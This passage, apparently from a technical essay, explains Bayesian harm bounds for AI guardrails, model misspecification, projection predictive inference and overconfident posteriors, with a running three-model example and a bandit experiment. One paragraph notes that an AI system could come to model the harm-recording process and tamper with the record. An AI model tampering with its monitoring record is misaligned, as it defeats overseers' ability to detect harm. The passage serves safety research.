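So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true model never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This bound holds from the first step, not just after some unknown $N$, and it holds even if the list contains duplicates. For C in the running example, with $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bound is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

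In general one cannot raise this floor. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two models whose predictions of the data differ only for the first observation. The true model gives the value 1 a probability of $\delta$, the other gives it a probability of 1, and both then predict the same fair coin flips. With probability $\delta$ the first observation is a 1. If the true model's prior was small, its posterior then drops to little more than $\delta$ times that prior. It stays there because both models give every later observation the same probability. BMA still gives the coin flips their correct probabilities, so accurate predictions of the data are compatible with a permanently low posterior on the true model. This matters if the two models differ about a harm that the data do not record.

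A related problem arises when the data contain only a record of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the intended model, which predicts whether harm occurs, with a model that predicts whether the recording process reports it. The two agree as long as the process works. If it ever fails, the data will favour the model of the record, because the recording process generated them. (R) then holds for that model instead of the intended one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if the intended model counts tampering with the record as a harm, a system could at least try to avoid the first instance of tampering.

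### The most pessimistic retained model

The floor leads directly to a harm bound, though a weak one. If $P(M^* \mid D_t)$ is at least $\delta P(M^*)$, then

$$h^*(x) \le \max_k \frac{P(M_k \mid D_t)\, h_k(x)}{\delta\, P(M^*)}$$

because the true model is one of those over which the maximum runs (R). (On an infinite list the maximum becomes a supremum.) The division by $\delta P(M^*)$ often makes the result useless. In the example it multiplies everything by 200, and before any data the "probability" comes out at 9.

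The better bound discards implausible models and then takes the rest at their word. Rank the models by posterior probability, from highest to lowest. With a cut-off $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, retain the $n$th model if

$$P(M_{(n)} \mid D_t) \ge \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{n} P(M_{(m)} \mid D_t)$$

In words, a model stays if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the models ranked above it. The top model always stays, and for any $\alpha$ above zero the retained set is finite even when the list is infinite. The sum on the right never exceeds one, so the set includes every model with a posterior of at least $\alpha$.

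Now choose $\alpha < \delta P(M^*)$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ the posterior of the truth stays above $\alpha$ at every step, and so the truth stays in the set (R). The harm probability of the most pessimistic retained model is then an upper bound on the true one:

$$h^*(x) \le \max_{M_k \text{ retained}} h_k(x) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } x$$

Cohen and colleagues originally devised the retention rule for a system that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model of the demonstrator assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Their equivalent guarantee is that the true model stays in the set with probability at least $1 - \alpha/P(M^*)$. Lattimore and colleagues had used a similar set eight years earlier. In terms of posteriors, it permanently drops a model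 once its probability falls below $\delta P(M^*)$.

All three versions need the prior probability of the true model, which nobody knows, because the analyst chose the priors without knowing which model is true. On a finite list, the analyst can use the smallest prior to be safe, or give every model the same prior, as Lattimore and colleagues do. On an infinite list, the priors have to shrink towards zero, so no single $\alpha$ is small enough for every model. Cohen and colleagues advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior, but admit that they have no general guidance on how to estimate that prior.

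In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the requirement on the list as "a sufficiently broad prior". Here "sufficiently" must mean both that the truth is on the list and that its prior is large enough for the chosen $\alpha$. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the harm bounds, objects that the theorem has no approximate version for a list that narrowly misses the truth. The correctness of the proof does not depend on whether a real system could meet the requirement.

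Being pessimistic should cost less as data accumulate, since the models that remain have all had to predict the same observations. Cohen and colleagues prove that the retained models' predictions do converge on the true ones (R). More precisely, take the lowest probability that any retained model gives to each outcome. The squared gaps between these and the true probabilities, summed over all outcomes and all time, have an expected total of at most

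$$\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{P(M^*)} + 12\right)$$

For the running example with $\alpha = 0.004$ this is about 3.9 billion, so the formula guarantees eventual agreement but gives no useful estimate of when it will happen. In practice, agreement can come quickly. Cohen and colleagues simulated an assistant that learns to pick restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of how the human agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the assistant asked the human for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The guarantee covers only outcomes that the system observes, so the retained models may go on disagreeing about harms that never appear in the data.

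### The running example with C on the list

Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.004$. The smallest prior on the list is C's 0.10, so $\delta P(M^*)$ is at least 0.005 and the condition $\alpha < \delta P(M^*)$ holds whichever model is true. If C is true, it stays in the retained set throughout with probability at least 95%. (Cohen and colleagues' form gives 1 − 0.004/0.10, or 96%.) As long as C is in the set, the bound is at least 2%, above the 0.99% blocking threshold, so the guardrail blocks.

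At the start all three models are in the set and the bound is 10%, from B. If the outcomes are all normal, B drops out after the 22nd and the bound falls to 2%, from C. The history with 92 normal outcomes and 8 minor faults separates this method from the others:

| Method | Harm estimate after 100 outcomes without harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.17% | Allow |
| Model with the highest posterior × harm probability | 0.1% | Allow |
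| Weak bound, divided by $\delta P(M^*)$ | 19% | Block |
| Most pessimistic retained model | 2% | Block |
| Truth (model C) | 2% | Block |

BMA weights C's harm estimate by C's posterior of 3.9%. The retained-set guardrail gives that estimate full weight, because 3.9% is well above the cut-off. If a harm occurred next, BMA's estimate would rise only to 0.95%, still just low enough to allow another action.

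The 95% guarantee can fail. If 19 minor faults occur before the first harm, C's posterior falls below the cut-off and C leaves the set. The chance of this is $0.8^{19}$, or 1.4%, because four in five abnormal outcomes are minor faults. Once B has also left, only A remains, and the guardrail allows the action because the bound is then 0.1%.

If A is the true model, the guardrail should allow the action, but it keeps blocking it until C leaves the set. Minor faults favour A only slightly, so the log odds move from C towards A by an average of 0.018 nats per observation. At that rate, C leaves the set after about 220 observations. A deployed guardrail might never get that many, because a blocked action produces no outcome to learn from. A larger $\alpha$ would shorten the wait but weaken the protection against C.

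### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated ten-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms, and learns about their rewards from the results. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either 0 or 1. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1 for that arm, and each actual reward adds normally distributed noise with variance 1.

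There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden vectors, and each is a model here. The simulation draws the true one at random at the start of every episode, and the agent begins with a uniform prior over all of them, so the true model is always on the list (R). The agent tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards, so its data depend on its earlier observations.

The harm in this game is an explosion that ends the episode and counts as the agent's death. It happens when a reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at the average reward of the best arm. The best arm therefore explodes half the time, and the agent has a reason to want the most dangerous arm. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

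The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several rejection thresholds:

- one that uses the model with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, although its assumptions of independent data and distinct models do not hold here;
- one that uses the most pessimistic retained model, for a range of values of $\alpha$;
- one that uses BMA's harm probability, which the paper calls the posterior predictive;
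- one that "cheats" by using the harm probability under the true vector.

The cheating guardrail prevented all deaths when the rejection threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 0.1, a moderately high share of agents died, even though the guardrail used the true harm probabilities. Small risks add up over many steps. If every action carried a 10% risk of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps. Even with perfect harm estimates, the threshold should depend on the number of actions.

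The retained-set guardrail's performance depended almost entirely on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it used little more than the leading model and rarely rejected an action, so agents often died before they could collect much reward. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected nearly every action, and both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as BMA. The guardrail that maximises the product was about as conservative as the retained-set guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

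BMA did well here. It prevented all deaths at low thresholds, and at higher ones it lost slightly more agents than the cheating guardrail and earned somewhat less. This is expected when the truth is drawn at random from the prior, because BMA's probabilities are then correct on average over the episodes. The pessimistic bound is meant for someone who cannot count on that and worries that the prior gave the true model little weight. An experiment that draws the truth uniformly and starts from a uniform prior never creates that situation, so it is a poor test of the benefit of the extra caution.

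A second test measured how often the bound held when the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For large $\alpha$, the retained-set estimate exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for the most dangerous arm, whose true harm probability is always 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The high overall rate came from the safer arms. A guardrail matters most for dangerous actions, so the share of all actions on which its bound holds is a misleading measure of its quality.

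The theorem requires a very small $\alpha$. Each vector has a probability of 1/1,024 under the uniform prior, so with $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 vectors are then in the set at the first step, and the guardrail rates each arm using the vector that makes it look most dangerous. In the experiment, values of $\alpha$ this small led to few deaths and little reward. The theorem's 95% guarantee does not cover the intermediate values that performed well.

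Longer lists make this worse. The logarithm of $1/P(M^*)$ limits BMA's total divergence from the truth, but $\alpha$ has to shrink in proportion to $P(M^*)$ itself. Realizability becomes more plausible if the list includes every computable model, with a prior that halves for each additional bit of program length. Cohen and colleagues mention such a prior for their imitator. If the true model takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about $10^{-301}$. BMA's limit is then 693 nats, which could be negligible per observation over a long stream of data. But $\alpha$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$, and a short program that predicts disaster would remain in the set until the data had counted against it by a factor of roughly $10^{300}$. Some such programs might fit every observation and never be removed. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, and ask whether one can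 limit how much harmless activity the guardrail would block as a result. They add that even approximating the retained set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

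## M-complete: judging usable models by a fuller model one believes

The harm bounds in the M-closed case need the true model on the list, so the guardrail must be able to run it. In the M-complete version of the running example, C is a simulation too slow for the guardrail to run, so it can run only A and B. The analyst believes that both are false, but can use C in advance to find out how well each would do in C's place.

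### Expected utility under the belief model

Bernardo and Smith treated the choice of a surrogate as a decision problem, and Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, organise a large literature around this idea. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the belief model, $M_{\text{bel}}$, fit it to the data $D$, and check it for faults.
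2. List the surrogates $M_1, \dots, M_K$ that are cheap enough to use.
3. For each surrogate, find the action $a_k$ that someone who trusted it would take. The action may be a decision, such as blocking, or a forecast.
4. Compute the expected utility of $a_k$ over the outcomes that the belief model predicts.
5. Use the surrogate with the highest expected utility.

The fourth step is the formula

$$\bar u(M_k) = \int u(a_k, \tilde y)\, P(\tilde y \mid D, M_{\text{bel}})\, d\tilde y$$

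Here $u(a_k, \tilde y)$ is the utility of taking action $a_k$ when the outcome is $\tilde y$. With a finite number of outcomes the integral is a sum, and a loss is a utility with its sign reversed. The surrogate determines only the action, and the probabilities of the outcomes come from the belief model. The formula contains no prior probabilities for the surrogates, so the analyst doesn't have to pretend that one of them might be true.

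If the action is a forecast and the utility is the log score, the best surrogate has the smallest KL divergence from the belief model. If the action is a single number and the loss is squared error, the expected loss is the variance of the belief model's prediction plus the squared gap between the surrogate's average prediction and the belief model's. Two surrogates with the same average then get the same score, however much they disagree about rare extremes. Squared error would therefore be a poor choice for comparing models of rare harms.

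A real guardrail also faces many kinds of action, so the analyst needs to average over those as well. Vehtari and Ojanen note that it is usually harder to model which situations will arise than to model the outcome in a given situation. A common compromise is to average over the situations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the data:

$$\bar u(M_k) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int u(a_k(x_i), \tilde y)\, P(\tilde y \mid x_i, D, M_{\text{bel}})\, d\tilde y$$

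This assumes that future situations will resemble past ones. An AI system that changes the kinds of action it proposes would break that assumption, even if the belief model were right about each action.

### The running example with C as the belief model

The table compares A and B under C, first by the log score and then by the guardrail's own loss.

| Model used | Expected log score under C (nats, lower is better) | Decision | Expected loss of that decision under C |
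|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.418 | Allow | 2.00 |
| B | 0.496 | Block | 0.98 |
| C itself | 0.375 | Block | 0.98 |

Although A forecasts better, B is the better guardrail because someone who trusts B blocks the action, as someone who trusts C would, while someone who trusts A allows it. B's estimate of harm is five times too high, but the error doesn't change the decision because 10% and 2% are both above the threshold of about 1%.

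The ranking depends on the stakes, so an analyst can't pick a surrogate without knowing how bad each kind of guardrail error is. Suppose that allowing a harmful action is $L$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The guardrail blocks the action under B when $L$ is above 9, under C when it is above 49, and under A when it is above 999. For $L$ between 49 and 999, which includes the example's 100, only B leads to the same decision as C. For $L$ between 9 and 49, only A does. Outside these ranges, all three lead to the same decision.

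The surrogates should not supply the probabilities for their own assessments. The estimated loss from A's decision is 0.10 under A, and that from B's decision is 0.90 under B, so A would be preferred because its estimate is more optimistic. Vehtari and Ojanen call this kind of comparison self-predictive and warn that it is highly sensitive to the models' assumptions. With the log score, for instance, it favours the model with the narrowest predictions.

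If there were only one kind of action, the analyst could store C's result and wouldn't need a surrogate. Surrogates are useful when there are too many possible actions to simulate in advance. B's success here would then matter little if B also blocked hundreds of actions that are safe according to C, and the average over situations would show this.

### Reference models and projection

Statisticians often call the belief model a reference model when they use it to judge others. It may include every available variable, or it may be a flexible model such as a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions. It may also be a Bayesian model average (BMA) over many models. Some critics object that a BMA brings back the assumption that one of its models is true. Vehtari and Ojanen reply that the average only needs to be rich enough to express what the analyst believes about future observations.

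In the reference predictive approach, the analyst fits each surrogate to the data separately, with its own prior, and then scores it under the reference model. When an analyst compares many models on the same data, the winner's score is usually partly due to luck. Scoring models under a reference model does not add this bias, because the comparison does not fit the data again. But if the reference model has already fitted noise in the data, the comparison will favour surrogates that share its errors.

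With a proper score, the reference model always scores best when it is also the standard for judging the models. The analyst therefore has to account separately for the reason to want a simpler model, either by subtracting a penalty for complexity or by accepting the simplest surrogate that scores nearly as well. For a guardrail, the reason would be that C takes an hour to run.

Projection goes a step further and fits the surrogate to the reference model's predictions instead of to the data. For a surrogate with parameters $\theta$, the simplest version chooses

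$$\hat\theta_k = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathrm{KL}\bigl( P(\tilde y \mid D, M_{\text{bel}}) \,\|\, P(\tilde y \mid \theta, M_k) \bigr)$$

The analyst now chooses the surrogate's parameters, so they need no prior. The surrogate can also reflect information it could not have learned by itself. For example, if it leaves out a variable, its predictions can still include some of the reference model's uncertainty about that variable.

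If the guardrail is fast enough to run both A and B, we can project C onto a mixture of their predictions, with weight $w$ on A and $1 - w$ on B. The divergence from C is smallest at a $w$ of about 0.86, where it is 0.007 nats, compared with 0.043 for A alone. This mixture puts the probability of harm at 1.5%, so the guardrail blocks the action. That probability is still lower than C's, and for $L$ between 49 and 67 the mixture would allow an action that C would block. A small KL divergence makes such disagreements rarer but does not rule them out.

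Meng Li and David Dunson proposed a different way to get weights from a reference model. With equal starting weights, theirs are

$$w_k \propto \exp\bigl(-n\,\mathrm{KL}(M_{\text{bel}} \,\|\, M_k)\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the number of observations. Their reference is a flexible model fitted to the data, and the divergences are estimates. If we use C as the reference, A gets a weight of 0.69 at $n = 10$ and the mixture's harm estimate is 3.2%. At $n = 30$ the weight is 0.91 and the estimate has fallen to 0.97%, just low enough to allow the action. As $n$ grows, the weights concentrate on A, because they depend on how close each surrogate is by itself. Projection instead looks for the combination that is closest to C, and here that combination makes the better decision.

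### What projection has achieved

Most work on projection is about choosing a small set of variables for a statistical model. McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) describe a typical workflow in *Advances in projection predictive inference*. The analyst starts with a surrogate with no variables and repeatedly adds the variable that brings its predictions closest to the reference model's. The analyst then uses cross-validation, which tests predictions on data held out from fitting, to measure how well the surrogate of each size predicts, and keeps the smallest one whose total log score is within 4 nats of the reference model's.

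In one of their simulations, 50 variables each carried a little information about the outcome, and the method kept 30 of them. The reference model can also differ in form from the surrogates. For a prostate cancer data set with 102 patients and 5,966 measurements, McLatchie and colleagues built a reference model from 101 summary variables and projected it back onto the original measurements. A guardrail could likewise use a simulation as its reference and a short formula as its surrogate.

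Until 2020, researchers had demonstrated the method only for Gaussian processes and generalised linear models, a broad family that includes ordinary regression. Catalina, Bürkner and Vehtari then extended it to data with groups, such as pupils within schools (*Projection Predictive Inference for Generalized Linear and Additive Multilevel Models*, 2020). They report that it can match the reference model's predictions with a much simpler model.

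In more recent work, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) examined whether one should simplify at all. *To select or not to select* uses simulated data to compare flexible models with simpler ones selected from the same family. The flexible models typically predicted new data at least as well, provided they had "predictively consistent" priors, which keep the range of outcomes expected before seeing data roughly stable as the model gains components. If every component instead gets its own wide prior, each addition widens that range, until the model gives a lot of probability to absurd outcomes. When a simpler model predicts better, Riha and colleagues take it as a possible sign of a bad prior.

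They still recommend projection for people who need a smaller model because of cost or because they have to explain it. In their experiments, a predictively consistent prior on the reference model also improved the search for variables. A surrogate makes sense for a guardrail that must return a result within a second, but there is no reason to expect the surrogate to be more accurate than the model it replaces.

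### Bailing out and bailing in

A belief model can identify the best surrogate on a list, but even that surrogate may be bad. Clarke and colleagues simulated prediction with a list poorly suited to the truth. In each round, they drew a function at random from one of seven classes, such as smooth waves, step functions and the Doppler function, and generated 100 noisy observations of it. Five methods then predicted one further observation using a list of 29 models, each with one more term than the last. The terms were Chebyshev polynomials, sines, or sines and cosines together (the Fourier series).

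No model on the list could reproduce the true function exactly, except for some of the smooth waves. These problems are M-complete in the sense that a true model exists, but the methods never had access to the true function, and nobody uses a belief model to score surrogates.

Three of the methods average over the models: BMA, stacking, and an average with weights from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The other two use medians. One uses a single model from the middle of the posterior distribution for every prediction. The other, the paper's own proposal, takes the weighted median of the models' predictions for each new case.

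The median methods usually did best in six of the seven classes, with the new one slightly ahead. For step functions and Chebyshev polynomials, both had an average error of about 1.15, against 3.6 for BMA and the AIC average and 3.8 for stacking. Even someone who knew the function would have an error of about 0.80 because of the noise. The exceptions included smooth waves with Chebyshev polynomials, where stacking did best, with an error of 0.83 against 1.01 for the new method.

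For the seventh class, the Doppler functions, all errors were between 0.79 and 0.85 and no method was consistently best. These functions never rise above 0.5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so no method could have gained much by learning them. That may account for the result without Clarke and colleagues' explanation, which is that the class is close to the M-open border.

The way the methods failed is more useful for choosing a list. Clarke and colleagues say that a predictor "bails out" when it defaults to the simplest model although the truth is complex. The median methods did this when they had only sine terms for functions produced by small neural networks. They chose the one-term model almost every time, and their average error was 8.5, compared with 0.94 with the Fourier series.

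Bailing out sometimes produces only small errors. The Doppler functions swing rapidly around zero, so a prediction of roughly zero is not far off. When the researchers removed the symmetry by making the waves positive everywhere, BMA no longer had the advantage it had shown with Chebyshev polynomials.

A predictor "bails in" when it falls back on its most complex model. For functions made of narrow bumps, the median methods bailed out at 100 observations. With 350 observations and a tenth of the noise, they bailed in if they had Chebyshev or Fourier terms, but still bailed out if they had only sines. Clarke and colleagues regard both as signs of an unsuitable list of models, although the most complex model is often the less harmful default. An analyst can watch for these signs without knowing the truth by recording which models the predictor relies on. A small data set may barely show rare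 harms, just as it may barely show narrow bumps, so a guardrail could easily bail out to a model that omits them.

The paper also tests the methods on the strength of 1,030 concrete samples. With polynomial terms, the median methods bailed in and had an average error of 64 by the end, while the three averaging methods had errors of about 36. With Fourier terms, the median methods got down to 16. But the average strength in this data set is about 36 megapascals, so predicting zero every time would also give an error of about 36. The averaging methods were probably doing something close to that with both kinds of terms. This is a reason for caution about the paper's ranking of BMA below the median methods, and Clarke and colleagues themselves call the gap theoretically surprising.

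### What the belief model has to get right

Suppose the analyst had believed A and considered C as a possible surrogate. Under A, the log score puts C 0.018 nats behind A. C does even worse under the guardrail's loss, because it blocks the action at an expected loss of about 1, while allowing the action has an expected loss of only 0.10 under A. The analyst would then reject C, the true model, and allow an action whose real expected loss is 2, even though every calculation was correct. A proper score computed under the belief model always ranks that model first, so the procedure can never show that a surrogate is closer to the truth.

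McLatchie and colleagues show the same dependence in a simulation. They generated 100 observations of a treatment and 70 other variables, and the outcome depended only on the treatment and 10 of those variables. They then used the same method to project two reference models that differed only in their priors. Projecting the model with a separate normal prior for each variable gave overconfident estimates of the treatment's effect. The estimates were well calibrated when the reference model instead had a prior on how much of the outcome's variation the variables explain together.

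A surrogate is therefore no better justified than the belief model behind it, and evidence for the belief model has to come from outside the procedure. McLatchie and colleagues recommend checking how much the belief model's conclusions depend on the prior, whether data simulated from it resemble the real data, and how well it predicts held-out observations. These checks can easily miss a rare harm. Under C, 13% of 100-action trials cause no harm, and after such a trial an analyst who believed A would find nothing wrong with it. Someone who trusts no belief model can instead score the surrogates by cross-validation, which uses held-out observations in place of the belief model's predictions.

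## M-open: what the ordinary posterior does when the true model is missing

Suppose nobody has thought of C. The analyst's list contains only A and B, each with a prior probability of 0.5, but the outcomes of a supervised trial still come from C. The analyst has no belief model to compare A and B against, so applies Bayes's theorem to the two. The results below require only that the true model is not on the list, so they also apply to someone who believes C but still runs the ordinary calculation on A and B.

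### Convergence to the closest model

Each observation moves the log odds between two models, on average, towards the one with the smaller KL divergence from the truth. On a finite list of models without free parameters, this determines the long-run result. If one model $M^\dagger$ is closer to the truth than all the others, then with probability one

$$P(M^\dagger \mid D_n) \to 1, \qquad M^\dagger = \arg\min_{M_k} \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, M_k)$$

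*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives typical conditions for this: all the divergences are finite, one model is uniquely closest, and every model has a positive prior. None of these conditions requires $M^\dagger$ to be close to the truth in absolute terms. A model can have a posterior of 99.9% and still predict badly if the others predict worse.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the classic result for parametric models. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually stays within a set of parameter values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. Jewson summarises this and later work as showing that Bayesian inference learns the parameter value whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is the true value if the model is correct. When the model is incorrect, the carrier may contain several values, and Berk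 gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them.

Longer lists of models need stronger assumptions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that a condition on the prior like the one in Schwartz's theorem is not enough to make the posterior concentrate when the true model is missing.

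Which model is closest can also depend on details that seem unimportant. The log score penalises near-zero probabilities heavily, so small changes in the tails of a model can lead to very different inferences, as Jewson notes. Suppose model A gave harm a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and moved the difference to minor faults. Its divergence from C would rise from 0.043 to 0.134 nats, and B, at 0.121, would become the closest model. The posterior would then concentrate on B, and the guardrail would block the action. The guardrail would be safer only because A was more wrong about harm, so this safety can't be relied on.

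### How averaging becomes selection

Since the posterior weights converge to one on A and zero on B, the BMA prediction converges to A's prediction. Yao and colleagues state the general result that, in both the M-complete and M-open cases, BMA asymptotically selects the single listed model closest in KL divergence. This would be welcome in the M-closed case, because that model is the true one, but here it means giving up a better prediction.

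Projecting C onto A and B gave a mixture with a weight of about 0.86 on A, which is much closer to C than A alone is. If the log odds moved exactly at their average rate of 0.078 nats per observation, the BMA weights would reach this mixture after about 23 observations and then continue past it. After about 30 observations, the harm estimate would drop below the blocking threshold of 0.99%, and it would keep falling towards A's 0.1%.

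This happens because the likelihood $P(D \mid A)$ is the probability of the data if A generated every observation, and $P(D \mid B)$ is the same for B. BMA expresses uncertainty about which model generated all the data, and that uncertainty should disappear as data accumulate. A mixture in which each outcome comes from A with probability 0.86 and from B otherwise is a third model. It is not on the list, so Bayes's theorem cannot give it weight, however well it would predict.

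BMA's guarantee still holds for data from any source, so its total log score is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, worse than A's. Averaging therefore loses very little compared with using A, the best single model on the list. But using A would allow an action that should be blocked.

### A fair coin and two biased models

When two models are equally far from the truth, the posterior does not stay near one half, even though the data favor neither model on average. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin. The list contains two models with equal priors, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Both have a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the truth.

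Each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$ to the log odds of the 0.6 model, and each tail subtracts 0.405. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Their average stays at zero, but after $n$ tosses their standard deviation is $0.405\sqrt{n}$, which grows without limit. The posterior stays between 1% and 99% only if the numbers of heads and tails differ by no more than 11. In a long run of tosses, that is rare:

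| Tosses | Data sets with both posteriors between 1% and 99% | Data sets with one posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 99.1% |

By symmetry, the posterior favours each model in half of these near-certain cases. The favoured model also changes within a single endless run, because a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. Near-certainty in one model eventually gives way to near-certainty in the other, after longer and longer waits.

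Bengt Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers two things we might want instead. The first is that each model's posterior should approach one half, since both models are false and equally far from the truth. The second, which is weaker, is that the chance of a posterior above, say, 0.9 should shrink to zero. Autzen proves that both fail when the models have parameters, with one model covering all biases towards heads beyond a fixed gap and the other covering the matching biases towards tails. In the limit, each model's posterior is 0 or 1, with probability one half each.

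The calculation is right if the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6. In that case, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses favour 0.6 by about 130 to 1. But a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads would give 506 heads or fewer only about once in a billion such experiments. The posterior odds don't reflect this because they only compare the two models. An analyst who also checked how well the 0.6 model fits the data would discover the problem. Autzen makes a similar point about a version without the gap between the two models, where the posterior over the coin's bias concentrates around one half even though the posteriors of the two models vary widely.

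Exact ties are unusual, but near-ties also cause trouble. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, which is closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of data sets. The log odds favour the better model by 7.4 nats on average, but their standard deviation is 11.5. The average grows in proportion to $n$ and the standard deviation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the posterior eventually settles on the better model. Until then, strong support for the worse model is too common. Its chance of a posterior above 99% is more than 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

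This does not happen when both models err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, but it can happen even when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu also compare two bell-shaped models that estimate the mean from the data but assume the wrong variance, one too large and the other too small. With 100 observations, the worse model gets a posterior above 99% in 5% of data sets.

### Near-certain evolutionary trees

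Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why the probabilities that Bayesian inference assigns to family trees of species often seem too high. Researchers infer these trees by comparing the species' DNA, and many have used Bayesian inference to do so since the 1990s. The first such calculation used 739 positions in the DNA of five species of great apes. The tree it favoured was biologically reasonable, but its posterior probability of 0.9999 seemed too high for so little data. Posteriors of 100% are now so common that researchers often report only the lower ones.

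Some of these probabilities must be misleading, because researchers have obtained conflicting trees, each with an extremely high posterior, from the same data under different assumptions about how DNA evolves. Results can also change with the choice of species, or when researchers analyse proteins instead of the DNA that codes for them.

Here, a model is a tree plus a description of how DNA changes along its branches. One of the trees is true, but the description of change is always a simplification, so every model on the list may be false. If several are about equally wrong, the coin result suggests that a large data set will strongly support one of them, possibly one with the wrong tree. Yang and Zhu suggest that this is a major factor behind the spurious probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the true tree in most real cases, so it is hard to say how much of the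 overconfidence it accounts for.

Their analysis also separates this problem from an older one, the "star-tree paradox", in which researchers simulate data from species that all split from a common ancestor at once, then fit only trees in which the splits happen one after another. As the time between splits shrinks to zero, these trees all make the same predictions as the simultaneous split. The posteriors then vary from one data set to the next but do not all go to 0 or 1. They go to those extremes only when the models are equally wrong and still make different predictions at their best-fitting parameter values.

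### Credible intervals of the wrong width

For a model with a continuous parameter, analysts usually report a credible interval, a range that contains, for example, 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is true and has a fixed number of parameters, with enough data a 95% interval normally contains the true value in about 95% of data sets. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows what changes when the model is false.

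Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the parameter value closest to the truth in KL divergence, and $\hat\theta$ the value that maximises the likelihood. Under regularity conditions, the posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on $\hat\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ still approaches $\theta^\dagger$. But for a single parameter and large $n$, the variances are

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nV}, \qquad \text{sampling variance of } \hat\theta \approx \frac{J}{nV^2}$$

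Here $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^\dagger$, and $J$ is the variance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood there. If the model is true, $J$ equals $V$ and the two variances agree. Otherwise the two variances generally differ, and more data do not correct the mismatch because both shrink at the same rate.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that estimates a mean and assumes a variance of 1. If the true variance is 9, the posterior is a third as wide as it should be, and a 95% interval contains the true mean in about 49% of data sets. If the true variance is below 1, the interval is too wide.

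A harm estimate can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a guardrail's model has an unknown rate of harm and treats actions as independent. In reality, actions come in batches of ten that share any software fault, so either all ten do harm or none does. With enough data, the posterior is centred on the true rate, but its standard deviation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The 95% interval then contains the true rate in only 46% of data sets. The true rate lies above the interval in 27% of data sets, while the analyst expects 2.5%.

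In that example, $\theta^\dagger$ is at least the true rate of harm. Often $\theta^\dagger$ isn't the quantity of interest, and the interval is then in the wrong place as well. Franssen (2025), in *Contributed discussion on: "Model uncertainty and missing data"*, simulates an outcome that depends on one variable but not on another, with true coefficients of 1 and 0. Some values of the relevant variable are missing, and the method fills them in using a false assumption about how the two variables are distributed. With 1,000 observations, the posterior means are 2.09 and −0.60, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the true values are roughly 11 and 6 standard deviations away. The model of the outcome was correct, and the error came entirely from the assumption used to fill in the missing values.

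### A regression that does not settle

So far, whenever one model was uniquely closest, the posterior has at least moved towards it. Grünwald and van Ommen report experiments in which it does not. Their list contains regression models of increasing complexity, and the simplest model contains the closest distribution and has a substantial prior probability. Yet as data accumulate, the posterior moves to more and more complex models, and its predictions become much worse than the simplest model's.

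In their simplest data source, a fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, $x$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and $y$ is random noise around zero. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are both exactly zero. The average of $y$ is zero for every $x$, so the right regression curve is a flat line. The models on the list are polynomials in $x$ with the same noise variance everywhere. They are all wrong about the noise, because the points at the origin have none. Those points cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. If the analyst removes them, Bayesian inference does very well.

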